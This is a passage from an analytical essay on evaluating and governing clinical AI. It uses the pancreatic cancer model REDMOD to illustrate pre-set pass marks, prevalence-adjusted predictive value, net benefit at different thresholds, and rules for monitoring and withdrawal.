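A research group should set its pass marks in advance, as the researchers in the MASAI breast-screening trial did, because developers who have spent years on a model may find reasons to accept whatever result they get. The pass marks should include a minimum for each hospital and for each group of patients large enough to test, because a model can perform well on average and still fail at one hospital or for one group.

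Whoever decides should have no financial stake in the model, should not be an author of the study, and should have the authority to refuse deployment. Lekadir and colleagues considered recommending that third parties carry out clinical evaluations, but decided this would be impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. An independent decision takes much less work than an independent evaluation, because the decision only requires comparing the results with the pass marks. A small research group could ask a clinician, a statistician and a patient representative from another hospital to decide. They might not spot errors in the data, but they could stop the developers from lowering the pass marks after seeing the results.

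### Applying the procedure to REDMOD

Suppose a hospital wants to use REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, on CT scans of people at raised risk, most of whom now wait for symptoms. According to BMJ Group, researchers still need to test it in people with unexpected weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes before doctors use it widely. The hospital would offer an MRI and repeat scans to anyone the model flags. A false alarm would mean extra scans, months of worry and occasionally an unnecessary biopsy. A patient whose cancer the model missed would be no worse off than now, provided doctors didn't treat a low score as reassurance.

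REDMOD's explanation reaches only grade 1, so its signal counts as unidentified. The tests on outside datasets don't make up for this, because they measured only specificity. The developers also acknowledge that their patients were not ethnically diverse.

The published results also come from a sample in which cancer was unusually common, which raised the share of REDMOD's alarms that were true to 36%. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* argues that researchers must report performance at the much lower prevalence expected in actual use.

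If 1% of the people scanned have a cancer that doctors will diagnose within three years, then 100 of every 10,000 have one and 9,900 do not. With a sensitivity of 73%, REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100. With a specificity of 81.1%, it would also flag about 1,871 of the 9,900. Only 73 of the 1,944 alarms, or 3.8%, would be correct.

The model's predicted risks need a similar correction. HealthDay (2026) reports that 156 of the 969 patients in the training set (16%) later developed cancer. If a model fitted to that mix gives someone a 50% risk, the true risk in a clinic with 1% prevalence would be about 5%. Moons and colleagues ask whether developers who artificially balanced the sick and healthy groups in their training data then recalibrated the model. A model needs the same correction whenever its study includes a far larger share of sick people than a clinic would.

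### Are 73 warnings worth 1,871 false alarms?

The answer depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good of finding a cancer. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) · pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of people tested. The threshold probability, pₜ, is the lowest risk of cancer at which the doctor and patient would choose the follow-up. Someone with a 2% threshold for an MRI would accept 49 false alarms to find one cancer, so each false alarm counts 0.02 / 0.98, or 1/49, as much as a cancer found. Someone with a 5% threshold would accept 19 false alarms per cancer found.

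- At 2%, net benefit = 0.0073 − 0.1871 / 49, or about 0.0035.
- At 5%, net benefit = 0.0073 − 0.1871 / 19, or about −0.0025.

A net benefit of 0.0035 is as good as finding 35 cancers per 10,000 people with no false alarms. Following up nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would do better without REDMOD at the 5% threshold. Following up everyone would have a net benefit of about −0.010 at the 2% threshold, so the model also does better than that.

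The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Scenario, per 10,000 people | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy, 1% prevalence | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% | 0.0035 | −0.0025 |
| Prevalence of 0.1% | 7 | 1,888 | 0.4% | −0.0031 | −0.0092 |
| Specificity of 87.5% | 73 | 1,238 | 5.6% | 0.0048 | 0.0008 |
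| Sensitivity of 40% | 40 | 1,871 | 2.1% | 0.0002 | −0.0058 |

The second row shows why a hospital shouldn't run REDMOD on every abdominal scan. Other models have the same problem with rare cancers. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of models that use health records, in which fewer than 1% of the models' alarms would be true if they were used on the general population.

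The third row uses REDMOD's specificity on the public NIH dataset. That higher specificity alone would make the model worth using at 5%, but the figure comes from only 80 people. A hospital could also reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags a scan. REDMOD would then miss more cancers, and the hospital would need to know how many before repeating the calculation.

These figures probably overstate REDMOD's benefit, because they are correct only if every cancer it flags leads to a useful early diagnosis. The pancreas looks normal on these scans, so surgeons would have nothing to remove yet, and the patient would have to return for more scans until a tumour appeared. If the repeat scans led to a usefully earlier diagnosis in only half of the 73 cases, the net benefit at 2% would fall to about −0.0002.

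The hospital can use the same formula to set its pass marks. With 1% prevalence and REDMOD's rate of false alarms, the model has to catch at least 39 of 100 future cancers to break even at a threshold of 2%, 58 at 3%, and 99 at 5%. A team that chose its threshold after seeing the results could therefore make REDMOD look either useful or harmful.

An independent decision-maker should refuse routine use on this evidence but approve a trial. Mayo Clinic has designed one, called AI-PACED. According to Mayo Clinic, it enrols people whose new-onset diabetes and validated risk scores put them at elevated risk, gives them a series of CT scans that REDMOD helps to read, and measures detection, false positives and clinical outcomes. If the trial has no comparison group, it will show how often the model is right but not whether using it helps patients live longer.

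### What is knowing the signal worth?

Suppose REDMOD relies partly on a shortcut, such as the timing of the dye that makes organs show up on CT. At a hospital that times the dye differently, REDMOD's sensitivity falls to 40%, while its specificity stays the same. At the 2% threshold, the net benefit then falls from 0.0035 to 0.0002 (last row of the table), which is equivalent to missing 33 more cancers per 10,000 people. The cost of running the software could easily outweigh the small benefit that remains.

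If developers knew about the shortcut, they could retrain the model on scans with varied dye timing, or the hospital could change its timing. Knowing about the shortcut would then make a difference of up to those 33 cancers per 10,000 people.

If nobody could fix the model, knowing whether it relies on a shortcut would be valuable only if it changed the hospital's decision. At a threshold of 2%, it wouldn't, because the net benefit is positive either way (leaving out running costs). At 3%, using the model is equivalent to finding about 15 cancers per 10,000 people if there is no shortcut, and to losing about 18 if there is one. If the chance of a shortcut is 30%, a hospital that used the model without checking could expect a gain of 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 18, or about 5. A hospital that checked first, and used the model only if there was no shortcut, could expect 0.7 × 15, or about 10.5. Knowing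 is therefore worth the equivalent of finding about five more cancers per 10,000 people.

A local test could reveal the drop in sensitivity but not its cause. That might be enough for a single hospital. But if 50 hospitals want the model, each would have to collect scans from dozens of future cancer patients. If developers had shown that dye timing was the problem, each hospital could check its own timing in an afternoon.

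### Low-harm and high-harm uses of the same model

A group using this procedure can approve an unexplained model for one use and reject it for another. Suppose a hospital uses a high REDMOD score only to prompt a check of weight and blood sugar at the patient's next visit. The check is cheap and almost harmless, so doctors might accept 199 false alarms per cancer, a threshold of 0.5%. If the checks lead to earlier diagnoses, the net benefit is 0.0064. It would still be 0.0031 if a shortcut had cut sensitivity to 40%. The hospital could reasonably start after external validation and a successful silent trial, even if nobody could explain the signal.

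Suppose another hospital already scans its high-risk patients every six months and wants to save money by stopping the scans for anyone with a low score. Of 10,000 people, REDMOD would give low scores to 8,056, including 27 with a future cancer. With the shortcut, it would give low scores to 8,089, including 60 with a future cancer. These patients would lose scans that might have found their cancer, and the hospital might not learn of the mistake until they had symptoms.

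If a model only prompts extra checks, patients still get their usual care when it fails. A model that cancels scans takes some of that care away, so the hospital should require a randomised trial before deploying it, even if its AUROC is high.

### Does asking for an explanation delay the benefit?

Supporters of opaque models object that patients suffer while researchers look for explanations. This is a strong objection to requiring an explanation, because the Taiwanese ECG alerts seem to have prevented deaths.

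The procedure avoids most of this delay by accepting a randomised trial in place of an explanation. Trials also take time, and some patients will miss out. If REDMOD works as published, each year of delay would mean 73 fewer early warnings and 1,871 fewer false alarms for every 10,000 people who would have had a scan that year. At a threshold of 5%, the delay would therefore do more good than harm.

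Hospitals can reduce the harm from delaying a model by introducing it in one department after another, in random order. Some patients get it immediately, and the departments still waiting serve as the comparison group. Developers can look for the signal during the trial. If they find it, later hospitals may need to test the model less.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A model that passes every test can still fail later if the hospital's equipment or patients change. Lekadir and colleagues advise hospitals to log the model's predictions and the clinicians' decisions, and to audit performance periodically, for example every year. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warn of "silent failure", in which a model seems to run normally while becoming less useful. They call for minimum standards for detecting this decline, how often hospitals report on performance,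 tracking separate groups of patients, and responding when performance drops.

To detect the shortcut in the REDMOD example, the hospital has to follow up on who develops cancer. The alarm rate is the easiest thing to monitor, but it would barely change. The model would flag 19.4% of people when it worked properly and 19.1% after its sensitivity fell to 40%, because almost all the alarms are false in both cases.

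The group could, for example, check the first 20 people diagnosed with pancreatic cancer after REDMOD scored their scans, and suspend the model if it had flagged ten or fewer of them. Under this rule, the group would have about a 2% chance of wrongly suspending the model if its sensitivity were still 73%, and about an 87% chance of suspending it if sensitivity had fallen to 40%.

If the hospital counted cancers too early, it would overestimate the model's sensitivity. People flagged by the model get extra scans, so doctors will find their cancers first, and an early count would include too few of the cancers in people the model didn't flag. To avoid this, the hospital could wait until everyone had been followed for three years, or offer the same extra scans to a random sample of people with low scores.

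Poor results shouldn't be the only reason to withdraw a model. A group could agree in advance to suspend it if:

- the seller updates the software, or the hospital replaces a scanner, until the model passes a new local test;
- someone shows that the signal is spurious for this use;
- accuracy in any large group of patients falls below the pass mark;
- the hospital no longer has the staff to follow up the alarms.

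The plan should name the person who can switch the model off and describe what staff will do without it. Otherwise, a department that has reorganised its work around the model may struggle to stop using it.

A more serious objection is that monitoring finds harm only after patients have suffered it. This is largely true in the REDMOD example. At 1% prevalence, the hospital would need to scan about 2,000 people to get 20 cancer cases, and might then wait up to three years for the diagnoses. A model with 73% sensitivity would flag about 15 of the 20, and one with 40% sensitivity would flag eight. About seven people would therefore have missed an early warning before the rule took effect, and more would miss one during the wait because the hospital would keep scanning new patients.

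The hospital can prevent some of this harm by testing REDMOD on stored scans before deployment. If the model flagged 73 of 100 old scans from people who later developed pancreatic cancer, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 64% to 81%. This would rule out a fall to 40% without putting any patients at risk. But the test can't show how well the model will work if the hospital later buys a new scanner.

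How much a group can rely on monitoring depends on how soon it can detect mistakes. When software flags an aneurysm on a brain scan, a radiologist can usually confirm or reject it the same day, so a sudden rise in false alarms would be obvious within weeks. A model that predicts cancer years ahead may be used on hundreds of patients before anyone notices a problem, so the group needs much stronger evidence before deploying it.
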